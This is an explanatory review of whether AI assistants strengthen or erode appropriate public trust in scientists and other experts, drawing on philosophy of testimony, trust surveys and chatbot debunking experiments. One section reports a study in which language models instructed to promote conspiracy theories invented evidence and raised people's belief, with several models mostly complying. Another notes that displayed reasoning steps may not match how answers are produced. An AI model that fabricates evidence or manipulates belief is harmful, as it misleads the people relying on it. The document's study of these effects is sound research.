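# Whether AI assistants strengthen or erode appropriate public trust in expertise

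## What it means to trust experts appropriately

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots and AI search answers, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, that the public uses to get information. People ask them questions about science, health and news that they might once have taken to a doctor, a newspaper or a reference book, and many of the answers rest on the work of human experts. Using AI assistants this way could therefore change how much people trust those experts. Whether that change would be good depends on how much trust the experts deserve, which is harder to find out than how much people trust them.

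Trust here means epistemic trust, the willingness to accept a claim because of who makes it when one cannot check it oneself. It covers a patient's trust in a diagnosis and a newspaper reader's trust in a climate scientist, and it extends fairly naturally to a chatbot user's trust in what the chatbot writes about medicine or climate.

### Why laypeople have to judge the source

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) is a classic statement of the layperson's problem. It begins with a list of things Hardwig believed without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his own irregular heartbeat was premature ventricular contraction. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because there is too much of it and much of it makes sense only after long training.

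Hardwig argues that a layperson with no evidence for a claim can still rationally believe it if they have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for it. They may know, for example, that the expert has carried out the inquiry the claim requires. He holds that the belief is rational even if the layperson could never do that inquiry, assess its results or understand them if the expert explained. He gave his own belief in relativity as an example, having tried and failed to master freshman calculus. But the layperson's reasons are unusual because they concern the expert, and learning that physicists have a case for relativity does not make that case any stronger.

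In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi accepts that B depends on A but rejects the idea that B has no evidence. This objection has some merit, since the word of a reliable witness ordinarily counts as evidence. Whether or not B has evidence, B's belief depends on A's inquiry.

A layperson may want to avoid depending on experts by reading up on a subject. Hardwig grants that this can work for a few topics, but argues that someone who does it for every topic ends up with cruder and less tested beliefs than the experts could have supplied. Asking a second doctor about the first only lengthens the chain of dependence. Asking a chatbot presumably does too, because the user then needs reasons to think that the assistant passes on what the expert found, as well as reasons to trust the expert. Few people try to check for themselves anyway. The Oxford Scientist's *Public Attitudes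 to Science Survey 2025* reports that, in the UK's official survey, 11% of people verify science information themselves, while almost half rely on their trust in the scientific process or in the source.

Deference is harder when experts disagree. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to justifiably believe one of two rival experts: the arguments each side gives, agreement from other experts, ratings and credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

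Experts' arguments give a novice limited help in deciding whom to trust, because much of what an expert offers in support of a conclusion is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether it is true. The novice can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman thinks this is some sign of the first expert's greater expertise. He is much warier of quickness and smoothness, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can have both without knowing more. The same caution applies to AI assistants, which produce quick, smooth answers on nearly any topic.

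Counting how many people agree with a claim can also mislead. A guru's followers add nothing to his credibility if they would have agreed with whatever he said, and hearing a rumour a fourth time does not make it better supported. Similarly, if two chatbots agree because both drew on the same web page, the second adds little or nothing to the support for the claim. Track records look more promising for a layperson, since anyone can see whether some expert statements turned out to be right, but somebody has to record the results.

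The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, objects to treating more trust as the goal. "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life," she says. She wants more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy, and she judges trustworthiness by competence, honesty and reliability at a particular task. One might trust a schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. People can trust too much or too little, and O'Neill gives an example of each in *What makes a Good Auditor?*. Some people handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, while some parents refused the MMR vaccine and left their own and other people's children at risk of measles.

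### Expertise, integrity and benevolence

Psychologists studying how people judge a source in practice have repeatedly identified three qualities that matter: expertise (whether the source knows), integrity (whether it is honest) and benevolence (whether it means well). *Measuring Laypeople’s Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* (Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, 2015) introduced a questionnaire to measure them, the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory. People read something by an expert they have never heard of, then rate the author on a seven-point scale between pairs of opposite adjectives.

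The researchers had 237 people rate the author of a made-up science blog post on 18 pairs of opposite adjectives. They then ran a factor analysis, a technique that groups items whose ratings rise and fall together. It sorted 16 of the pairs into three groups, and the researchers dropped two more after a second round with 345 students. Of the 14 that remain, six measure expertise (competent–incompetent, qualified–unqualified), four integrity (honest–dishonest, fair–unfair) and four benevolence (moral–immoral, considerate–inconsiderate). One of the dropped pairs was reliable–unreliable, because its ratings tracked two groups at once. The inventory therefore has no item for reliability itself, which O'Neill treats as a separate test.

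In a third study, 137 people rated six possible authors of a neurology post, each described as especially good or bad on one quality. A medical student three semesters into the course scored 3.80 on expertise, and an internationally recognised professor scored 6.37. Doubts about honesty also lowered perceived expertise. A university neurologist who had withheld inconvenient findings scored 2.40 on integrity and only 4.75 on expertise, more than a full point below the 5.90 for a neurologist who published all his data. Inexperience had less effect on perceived integrity, with the student scoring 0.37 points below the professor.

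People in this study rated an expert's expertise lower if the expert was dishonest, but hardly rated a person's character lower for being a beginner. One description may have been stronger than the other, and the raters were mostly young, well-educated German speakers, so the exact sizes of these effects deserve little weight. The asymmetry still suggests that any source's mistake will damage trust more narrowly if readers attribute it to ignorance than if they attribute it to bad faith.

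In a related study, *Trust in science during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Reif, Guenther and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,541 South African internet users in late 2020. They added two qualities, transparency and openness to dialogue, and sorted respondents into four groups by their pattern of answers. The most trusting group rated scientists particularly highly for benevolence, while the less trusting groups gave their highest ratings for expertise. The differences were subtle, but they fit a familiar kind of sceptic who accepts that scientists know their subject but wonders whose interests they serve.

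All of these ratings record how trustworthy a source seems. A confident fraud could score well on every item.

### Matching trust to reliability

Engineers found the same problem in people who work with machines. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed why people so often rely on automation badly. They define misuse as relying on a system inappropriately, and disuse as rejecting a system that could have done the job. Their remedy is calibration, which means trusting a system to the extent that it is capable. Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, applies this to driving. Drivers who distrust a capable automated car keep control and lose the benefit, while those who overtrust one endanger everyone on the road.

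Appropriate trust in a source of information matches the source's reliability and changes when that reliability changes. Overtrust means trusting a source more than its reliability warrants, and undertrust means trusting it less.

A user's trust in a source can look appropriate overall but be wrong on each kind of question. Suppose a source is right 95% of the time on school-level science and 60% of the time on the doses of uncommon drugs, and a user accepts 80% of its answers on both. The user undertrusts the source by 15 percentage points on science and overtrusts it by 20 on drug doses. If the two kinds of question come up equally often, the source is right 77.5% of the time overall, so the user's 80% acceptance rate looks almost perfect. A pollster who asked only how much the user trusts the source would miss both errors.

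Suppose the user asks 1,000 questions of each kind and cannot tell which answers within a kind are false. The table compares the 80% habit with two ways of changing it.

| Answers the user accepts | False answers accepted | True answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on both kinds | 360 | 310 |
| 90% on both kinds | 405 | 155 |
| 95% on science, 60% on drug doses | 288 | 288 |

Raising trust across the board leads people to accept 155 more true answers, but also 45 more false ones. Of those false answers, 40 are about drug doses, where the gap between trust and reliability grows from 20 points to 30. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong dose does. Matching trust to reliability on each kind of question involves no such trade-off compared with the original habit, because people reject fewer true answers and accept fewer false ones. Average trust falls slightly, from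 80% to 77.5%, so the improvement could show up in a survey as a decline.

Matching the rates is only a start. A user who accepts 60% of the drug answers at random still accepts 240 wrong doses, whereas a user who could pick out the true answers would also accept 60% but none of the wrong doses. Lee and See use the word "resolution" for how precisely a person's trust follows differences in capability. The rates can also stop matching over time. If the developer improves the source until it gets 85% of doses right, a user who keeps accepting 60% is now undertrusting it.

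### The assistant, its sources, scientists and science

Someone who consults an AI assistant can trust or distrust at least four things: the assistant, the source it cites, scientists as people, and science as an institution, meaning the system of funding, review and publication that is supposed to catch scientists' mistakes. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a vaccine is safe in pregnancy, and it answers yes and links to a national health agency's summary of researchers' trials. She might think the chatbot is good at finding pages but the agency is politically compromised, or admire the researchers but suspect the system that decides which trials get funded.

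Reif and colleagues similarly distinguish between science as a system, its organisations and individual scientists, and they point out that people can also trust or distrust whoever conveys the message.

In practice, people hold these attitudes to different degrees. In February 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 67% of US adults had confidence in career scientists at federal health agencies, but only 43% had confidence in the agencies' leaders. Becker's Hospital Review's *Public confidence in federal health agencies falls for 2nd year* (2026) reports that confidence in the agencies to provide trustworthy health information fell from 74% to 76% in 2024 to 60% to 62% in 2026. An assistant that cites one of these agencies is therefore using a source that many readers have recently come to doubt, whatever they think of the assistant or of scientists.

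Trust in scientists also depends on who employs them. Times Higher Education's *Public losing trust in scientists, finds major UK poll* (2026) reports that 87% of people in the UK trust university scientists to follow rules and regulations, compared with 69% for government scientists and 48% for scientists in private companies. Trust depends at least as much on who passes the information on. For *Public Attitudes to R&D 2025* (2026), the Campaign for Science and Engineering, a British advocacy group, asked 8,000 UK adults whose information about research and development they would trust, and 81% named researchers as trustworthy while 38% named journalists. People can therefore respond very differently to the same finding depending on who tells them about it, and some now hear about findings from AI assistants.

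Survey items often combine trust in scientists with trust in science as an institution. Verasight's *How much trust people place in science and scientists* (2026) uses agreement with a single statement, "I trust science and scientists." Someone who likes scientists but distrusts the institution has no good way to answer.

### How much people trust scientists now

By most measures, trust in scientists is fairly high, though the level depends a good deal on the question asked. *The surprising truth about trust in science* (Pearson, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, collects much of the international evidence. The fullest source for Britain is Ipsos' *Public Attitudes to Science 2025* (2026), with 5,281 respondents, and the fullest for the United States is a long-running series from the Pew Research Center (2026), with 5,111 in the latest round.

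| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edelman Trust Institute, 28 countries, 2025, in Pearson | Trust in scientists | 76% trust them |
| Academic survey, 68 countries, 2022–23, in Pearson | Twelve questions on scientists' competence, integrity, benevolence and openness | Average of 3.6 out of 5 |
| Pew Research Center, US, published January 2026 | Confidence in scientists "to act in the best interests of the public" | 77% have at least a fair amount, 28% a great deal |
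| Verasight, US, May 2026 | "I trust science and scientists" | 68% at least somewhat agree |
| Ipsos, UK, February to July 2025 | Whether scientists make a valuable contribution to society | 82% think so |
| Ipsos, UK, same survey | Whether the science information people hear is "generally true" | 40% think so |

Edelman's figure of 76% for scientists is close to its figure for teachers (73%) and far above those for journalists (54%) and government leaders (49%). The Pew and Verasight figures for Americans, taken within a few months of each other, differ by nine points. This is probably in part because Verasight offered a neutral answer, which 19% of people chose, and Pew's scale has no midpoint.

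The British results of 82% and 40% come from the same questionnaire. The 40% is from a question about information that people hear, much of which reaches them through the media, friends and social platforms, although commentators sometimes cite it as a sign that people have stopped believing scientists. Britons' doubts about scientists themselves are about motives. Ipsos found that 43% consider scientists ethical and, according to Times Higher Education, only 6% consider them unethical. About as many people choose a middle position or say that it depends as call scientists ethical.

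O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, observed that people who tell pollsters they distrust scientists and engineers still rely on high-tech clinical tests and medical devices. She thinks conduct is often a better guide to trust than poll answers, at least where people have a choice. We also cannot tell from the table whether trust is appropriate without knowing how reliable scientists are on the matters people had in mind when they answered.

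Several of these measures have fallen over the years in which chatbots spread, but the timing fits poorly with chatbots being the cause. In the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since the 1970s, the share of people with a great deal of confidence in the scientific community dropped sharply in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. Pearson reports that confidence on Pew's measure fell from 87% in 2020 to 73% in 2023. Pew Research Center found that it then rose slightly, to 76% and 77% in the two most recent rounds, as chatbots were becoming common.

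Other explanations for the decline in confidence in scientists are more plausible than chatbots. Confidence in police officers, business leaders and elected officials also fell, which suggests a general loss of faith in institutions. Politics explains much of the rest. According to Pearson, confidence in scientists dropped from 85% to 65% among Republicans and people who lean Republican between 2020 and 2025, but barely changed among Democrats (91% to 90%). Anyone who blames chatbots would have to explain this difference between the parties.

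Another problem with the British trend is that the last survey before 2025 took place in 2019, so the pandemic and the arrival of generative AI both fall between the two surveys. Ipsos also switched in that period from face-to-face interviews to a mostly online questionnaire, and people may well be more polite about scientists to an interviewer than on a web form. Ipsos urges caution about one-off changes that nothing else explains. More In Common's *Britain talks trust in science* (2026) reports another much-quoted drop, from 63% to 34%, in the share of Britons who trust science "a lot". That drop is measured from 2020, when the first months of the pandemic had lifted trust in science in several countries.

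AI assistants could still be affecting trust in experts. Steady average trust could hide a gain among some users and a loss among others, and political influences on trust would mask a small effect. To find an effect, researchers have to compare people who use assistants with similar people who do not or, better, randomly assign people to use them or not.

### Four views of what assistants do

Assistants may strengthen appropriate trust by accurately explaining what experts have found and why. They may draw trust and reliance away from human experts and towards themselves, which is called displacement. Their visible errors, such as references to papers that do not exist, may lead people to distrust science. Or the effect may depend on how assistants present uncertainty and corrections.

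## The case that assistants strengthen trust in expertise

People who doubt an expert often have a particular reason for it, and experts rarely have time to address it. A doctor may know the trials behind a vaccine but not the video that frightened the patient. An AI assistant can use the evidence experts rely on to answer whatever argument the user brings, at any hour and for as long as the user wants. A doubter who learns why the experts reached their conclusion may come to accept it and perhaps trust those experts more next time. If the experts are reliable, the doubter had trusted them too little, and the change makes that trust more appropriate.

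Doubters' reasons vary so much that a standard rebuttal would miss many of them, and few human debunkers could prepare for them all. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues asked Americans why they believed one of six such theories. Sixty percent of the claims people gave in support of the "Great Replacement", the theory that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians, came from only one person each.

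Assistants might also reach people who no longer listen to experts. In Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, researchers ask whether AI can use evidence to persuade people who resist human sources because they distrust experts and other elites. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change* describes an early hint that it could, from an experiment with GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. People sceptical of human-caused climate change found the conversation disappointing but came away more supportive of the scientific consensus.

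### The founding experiments

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested the idea on 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Many psychologists thought such people were nearly impossible to persuade with evidence because the belief met a need for certainty or control. The researchers suspected that nobody had shown these people good enough evidence.

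Each participant described a theory they believed and the evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into a single statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then gave the model the participant's reasons and rating and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" the person out of the belief. The two exchanged three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group chatted with the same model about something unrelated. Afterward, everyone rated their original statement again.

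Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second, roughly 20% of its starting level. In standard deviations (*d*), the effects were 1.15 and 0.79, which is very large for a conversation of this length. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the treated believers finished below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the controls. The researchers followed up after ten days and after two months and found no significant return to the old belief.

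The conversations worked best on people who already trusted institutions and AI. This is a problem because assistants would have to reach people with little trust in institutions in order to repair it. Still, the researchers estimated that belief fell in every subgroup they examined, including people with minimal trust in AI.

### Harder beliefs and longer follow-ups

Rabb and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, could reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories among 1,224 Americans who believed them. These theories seemed likely to be hard to dispel because they are centuries old and bound up with prejudice. Belief fell by 13.1 points more than in a control conversation about working from home (*d* = 0.64), or about 16%.

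To check whether participants were simply giving the answer they thought was wanted, the researchers had another group read only a notice that called their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no argument against it. The notice made the desired answer just as obvious, but the conversation lowered belief by 9.3 points more. Among the 266 participants who started with an unfavourable view of Jews, the conversation improved that view by about 7 points out of 100 relative to the control. Across all participants, it made no significant difference to views of Jews.

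New conspiracy theories pose a different problem because nobody has yet collected the evidence against them. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited 472 people with conspiratorial views about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, within 11 days of the event. They also recruited 1,042 people with conspiratorial views about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, in the days after it. In both cases, discussing the theory with a language model lowered participants' belief in it by about 7 points relative to an unrelated conversation (*d* = 0.38 and 0.37), roughly half the effect on older theories. The discussions lowered belief by 5.6 points more than a static list of the known facts for Trump, and by 6.5 points more for Kirk.

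Climate scepticism is closer to the questions people ordinarily ask about science. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) describes two earlier sets of experiments, by Czarnek and colleagues and by Hornsey and colleagues, in which conversations with ChatGPT reduced people's reservations about climate science. In the paper's own experiment, with 1,201 people already worried about the climate, a personalised chatbot corrected misperceptions about which personal actions help.

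The effects in the founding experiments now look unusually long-lasting. Rabb and colleagues estimated that about half of the immediate change in antisemitic belief remained after a month. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of political opinion in the UK, put the figure at 36% to 42%. A single conversation can affect people's views for weeks, but it would be unwise to assume the full effect will last two months.

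### Why the conversations work

The researchers attribute people's changes of mind to relevant evidence that addresses their own reasons. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this in *Just the Facts* by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The first of their two experiments had 1,290 participants, and the table gives its main results.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
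|---|---|
| Nothing: the original conversation | 10.9 |
| The model had instructions to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| The model gave answers about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants took part in what looked like a debate | 11.9 |
| The model had instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

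Only removing evidence clearly weakened the effect. Without it, the model relied on analogies, stories and emotional appeals, which did little. For example, it asked people who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think of the victims.

The experiment was too small to detect differences below about 6 or 7 points, so tone and framing could still matter somewhat. The instruction to avoid evidence also removed citations and precise figures, so it is hard to say exactly what caused the effect.

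Belief in the conspiracy theories fell further when the model's first message contained more factual rebuttal. It also fell further when that message cited credible sources and expert consensus more, by 3.2 points for each standard deviation increase in such citations. Rapport, storytelling and empathy had no clear relation to the size of the change. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not randomly assign citations. Still, there is no sign that conspiracy believers, who might well have distrusted experts, reacted badly on average to references to them.

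Patience matters less than one might expect. In the second experiment, with 903 people, a single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. The gap was wider in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, where conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a static message. Perhaps back-and-forth matters more when people weigh a political opinion than when they check a factual claim.

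Evidence cannot fully explain why belief falls either. Costello and colleagues ran their first study of unfolding events when almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, yet belief in conspiracy theories about the shooting still fell. When they coded the conversations, they found that the model used evidence and reasoning less than it did with older theories and more often stressed how much was still unknown. Openly admitting what is not known apparently helps reduce belief too.

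### Whether the messenger matters

If the evidence is what persuades people, it should not matter much who seems to deliver it. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people talk with GPT-4o, telling some that they were talking with an AI and others that it was an expert. The label made no detectable difference to how much the conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs, and neither did making the model write in a more human style. About a fifth of the people in the "expert" group suspected an AI, but leaving them out did not change the result.

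In the same experiment, confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, but confidence in other beliefs that most experts reject, such as pseudoscientific claims, fell by only 5. Those other beliefs are arguably closer to what people might ask an assistant about.

A later experiment did find that it matters whether people think they are talking with an AI. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), 554 people in the US and UK with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine discussed a COVID conspiracy theory they believed. Participants who knew they were talking with an AI lowered their confidence in the theory by 7.9 points more than a control group. Those who thought they were talking with a human lowered it by 13.8 points more, although the same model wrote the messages with the same instructions.

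The supposed human was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, so medical authority cannot explain the difference. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, contrary to the hope that doubters will see a machine as impartial. The researchers excluded 87 people who saw through the deception, so the remaining participants may have been more credulous. The researchers suggest that people are warier of AI on health, or that chatbots' reputation had declined since the earlier experiment.

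Attacks on an assistant's motives also make it less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT make the case for academic economists' views to 2,144 Americans who disagreed with them, for example by believing that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants changed their minds 28% less, and argued back more, when they first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their own party, accompanied by a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from the other side. ChatGPT kept most of its effect, but an assistant that one party comes to see as an opponent will do less to persuade that party's voters to accept expert opinion.

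### The same method can promote falsehoods

The main objection comes from several of the same researchers. If people respond to what looks like evidence, a model can give them false evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned each to a model instructed to argue for or against it. The first three experiments had 2,724 participants and used versions of GPT-4o. A fourth, with 1,272, used newer models.

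| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

With the first two versions, the model was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at dispelling them. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation full of invented evidence. Participants could not check the claims as they read them, which is Goldman's problem of the novice who cannot tell whether an expert's statements are true.

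People also liked the misleading model slightly better. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger and said it told them more that was new to them. Trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the misleading conversations and by 0.37 after the corrective ones. The difference is small, and in the second experiment it was only marginally significant. Even so, trust rose after the model misled people, when appropriate trust should have fallen.

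The paper qualifies its own finding in two ways. The first is that the new beliefs were easy to undo. After the misleading conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI had deceived them, and a model then rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The participant whose belief in chemtrails had reached 99% finished at 10%. But the researchers disclosed the deception immediately and in detail, and people whom a chatbot misleads in ordinary life may never find out.

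A simple instruction also sharply weakened the misleading version. When the researchers required GPT-4o to use accurate and truthful arguments, it raised belief by only 4.6 points, while its ability to reduce belief hardly changed. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it did not, and it often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. The remaining 4.6-point effect is still a concern, because much of what the model wrote in favour of conspiracy theories was true, and it could still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

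Even without that instruction, GPT-5.2, one of the newer models, complied with requests to promote a theory only 21% of the time, and people who talked with it when it was told to promote a theory believed the theory 14 points less afterwards. The other three mostly complied. Conversations with an assistant therefore don't inherently move people towards expert opinion, and whether they do depends heavily on how the developer has trained and instructed the assistant.

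Some results do show an advantage for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. In the fourth, the researchers asked participants to draft a social media post about the theory and say how likely they were to share it. Arguments against the theory cut the proportion of people willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while arguments for it raised that proportion by at most 9 points. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe.

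### Belief in a claim and trust in an expert

Nearly all of these experiments measured belief in a claim before and after a conversation with a model instructed to change that belief. None measured whether people's trust in scientists, doctors or health agencies changed. There is strong evidence that assistants can bring people closer to expert opinion, but little evidence that they make people trust experts more.

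Belief in conspiracy theories is probably connected to distrust of experts. Many of these theories accuse officials or scientists of lying, so a person who gives one up loses a reason to doubt their integrity. In the founding experiments, belief in 15 other conspiracy theories, most of which participants had never discussed with the model, also fell by about 3 points, which suggests some wider effect. But a person might also conclude that the experts were right only in this case, or credit the chatbot. In the experiment with the unrestricted GPT-4o, trust in AI rose even after the conversations that argued against conspiracy theories, but nobody measured whether trust in experts rose too.

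The closest to a direct measure of trust comes from the studies of unfolding events, in which Costello and colleagues asked people how much they trusted the official explanation. After the attempt to assassinate Trump, the conversations did not significantly raise trust, perhaps because officials had not yet given a clear explanation. After the killing of Kirk, the conversations raised trust by 5.1 points relative to the unrelated conversation (*d* = 0.19), about half the size of the effect on belief. They did not raise trust significantly more than the static list of facts did, although they were clearly better at reducing belief. The officials were also investigators and politicians, and people may judge scientists differently.

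The follow-ups to those studies had mixed results. Two months after the first attempt on Trump, police found a gunman on one of his properties. Compared with the other participants, those who had discussed the first attempt with the model had about half the odds of believing that most people would never learn the truth about the new incident. A similar follow-up to the Kirk study, after an attack on a church in Michigan, found no effect on conspiracy beliefs about that attack, though general conspiracy beliefs were about 3 points lower.

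Few of the experiments resemble how people normally use an assistant. Someone who asks a chatbot about vaccines is not usually talking to a model instructed to change their mind. *Just the Facts* is reassuring on this point because it found that a model that only informed people worked as well as one that tried to persuade them. But even the informing model received a statement of the person's belief and instructions to offer counterarguments.

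Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to ordinary use in *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues*. They asked 149 American students to evaluate information about flu vaccination and climate change with ChatGPT, using whichever version they had, and collected the transcripts. ChatGPT mentioned agreement among experts in 92% of the conversations about climate and 44% of those about flu vaccines. It cited official agencies in 60% and 39%, respectively. So an ordinary assistant often cites experts without researchers instructing it to.

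The students' misconceptions about flu vaccination fell from 2.93 to 2.43 on a seven-point scale, and their attitudes to vaccination improved. Their misconceptions about climate change stayed at 2.20, which left little room for improvement, but their support for climate action rose slightly. The study had no comparison group, so some of the change could have come from answering the same questions twice. It also did not measure what the students thought of the experts ChatGPT had cited.

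The students also took part for course credit, and most participants in the other experiments were paid volunteers. Outside a study, a sceptic has to choose to raise the subject, which Rabb and colleagues consider a central obstacle to using debunking chatbots widely. *Using generative AI to increase sceptics engagement with climate science* suggests one way to begin addressing this. In an experiment with 2,000 people on a mock social media site, a language model reworded the headlines of climate science articles to better fit sceptics' outlook while keeping them accurate. People bookmarked and upvoted the reworded articles more, with the largest change among the most sceptical.

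## The case that assistants draw trust away from human experts

In the experiments on conspiracy theories, people moved closer to expert opinion by talking with a chatbot, and no expert took part. If they mainly learn that chatbots are a good place to get the facts, they may come to rely less on human experts.

The strongest argument that assistants draw trust away from experts starts with convenience. Suppose a woman notices a strange rash at eleven at night. A dermatologist can't see her for six weeks, but a chatbot answers within seconds and takes as many follow-up questions as she likes. Most of what it gets right comes from dermatologists' research and practice, but no dermatologist appears in the conversation. When the rash clears up, she credits the chatbot, and next time she asks it first. Dermatologists then have fewer chances to earn her trust, and she sees less need for them, although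 she depends on their work as much as before.

This could be a problem even if all the chatbot's answers were correct. Hardwig's layperson believes a claim because they have good reason to think an expert has looked into it. The woman with the rash knows only that the chatbot has been right before. She knows nothing about the people who did the research, and she would probably not notice if they became careless or lost their funding.

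But someone can start trusting a chatbot without trusting their doctor any less. Some displacement of trust might also be appropriate, if the assistant were more reliable than whomever the user would otherwise have asked. So evidence that people use and like assistants is not enough to show that assistants are drawing deserved trust away from experts.

### How many people ask assistants about health

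Chatbot use is growing. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 49% of US adults had used a chatbot by February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. Of those who had, 42% had used one to search for information and 20% to get medical advice, so roughly a tenth of all adults had asked a chatbot for medical advice. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of Americans use AI tools or chatbots for health information and advice at least once a month, up from 17% in 2024. KFF's figure is probably much higher than Pew's because it asked a broader question.

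*When ignorance induces reliance* (2026) calls the "increasing and indiscriminate use" of generative AI for science information a serious cause for concern. The polls confirm the increase, but it is harder to tell whether the use is indiscriminate. In the KFF poll, 56% of the people who used AI for health information were confident that they could tell true information from false, so a large minority used it without that confidence.

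The polls also don't show what people would have done without a chatbot. Some would have called a doctor, but others would have used a search engine, asked a relative or done nothing, and for them the chatbot didn't replace a call to a doctor.

### The experts drop out of sight

A page of search results at least shows several sources and who runs them. *Consumer and Patient Health Information Seeking With Generative AI Tools*, a scoping review of research on health questions, notes that people who ask an assistant often get one coherent answer instead of a set of sources to compare. The user then can't easily see whether experts agree, what their credentials are or who pays them, which is much of the evidence Goldman thinks a novice can use to judge them. If an answer combines a national guideline with a supplement seller's web page, both appear in the same tone.

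Many assistants link to their sources, so users could still find the experts, but few seem to follow the links. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) discuss Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results. Citing research by Chapekis and colleagues, they report that less than 1% of searchers click through to check a summary against its source. They take this as a sign that people treat the summary as an authority.

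The figure suggests that people who read an AI Overview rarely visit the sites of the experts behind it, but it is weak evidence that they are deferring to the summary. Someone who wants to know how many grams are in an ounce has no reason to read further. To show that the summaries reduce visits, one would also need to know how often people with similar questions opened a source when no summary appeared.

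For *When the source is a bot* (2026), Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari watched 30 adults work through science-related dilemmas with Google and with Bing-Chat in the summer of 2023. Bing-Chat, now called Copilot, was a Microsoft assistant that cited its sources. The researchers then interviewed the participants about how they had judged the information.

Participants often checked only whether Bing-Chat had summarised its sources accurately, not whether independent sources agreed. They judged the cited sources by whether the names were familiar, without examining the sources themselves. Many assumed that a machine would be right. All of them conversed with the assistant, but they did not use the conversation to test its credibility.

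Checking a summary against its source catches misquotation but not bad sources. A user who confirms that a chatbot has fairly summarised a supplement company's page gains a reason to trust the chatbot but learns nothing about whether the supplement works. If people mostly check this way, their trust in assistants could grow with every successful check while their opinion of experts stays the same.

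The participants knew researchers were watching them over Zoom, so they were probably more careful than usual. The study is better evidence of how people check than of how often they check. It is also small and dates from a few months after Bing-Chat's release.

### Fluent text and the look of expertise

Goldman warned novices not to mistake quickness and smoothness for knowledge. Lack and colleagues think that a newer feature of assistants, which developers call a chain of thought, makes this error easier to make. Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and many products show users these steps or a summary.

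The displayed steps read like a person thinking, and may move from one answer to a problem with it and then to another answer. Lack and colleagues argue that this makes the system look like something one could trust with a judgement. They do not think this alone makes people defer, because everyone knows people who can think but whom they would never ask to work out a drug dose. The user must also believe that the system knows better than they do, and computers' reputation for precision and objectivity encourages that belief. The steps can then pass for an expert's justification, even though they may not match the process that produced the answer.

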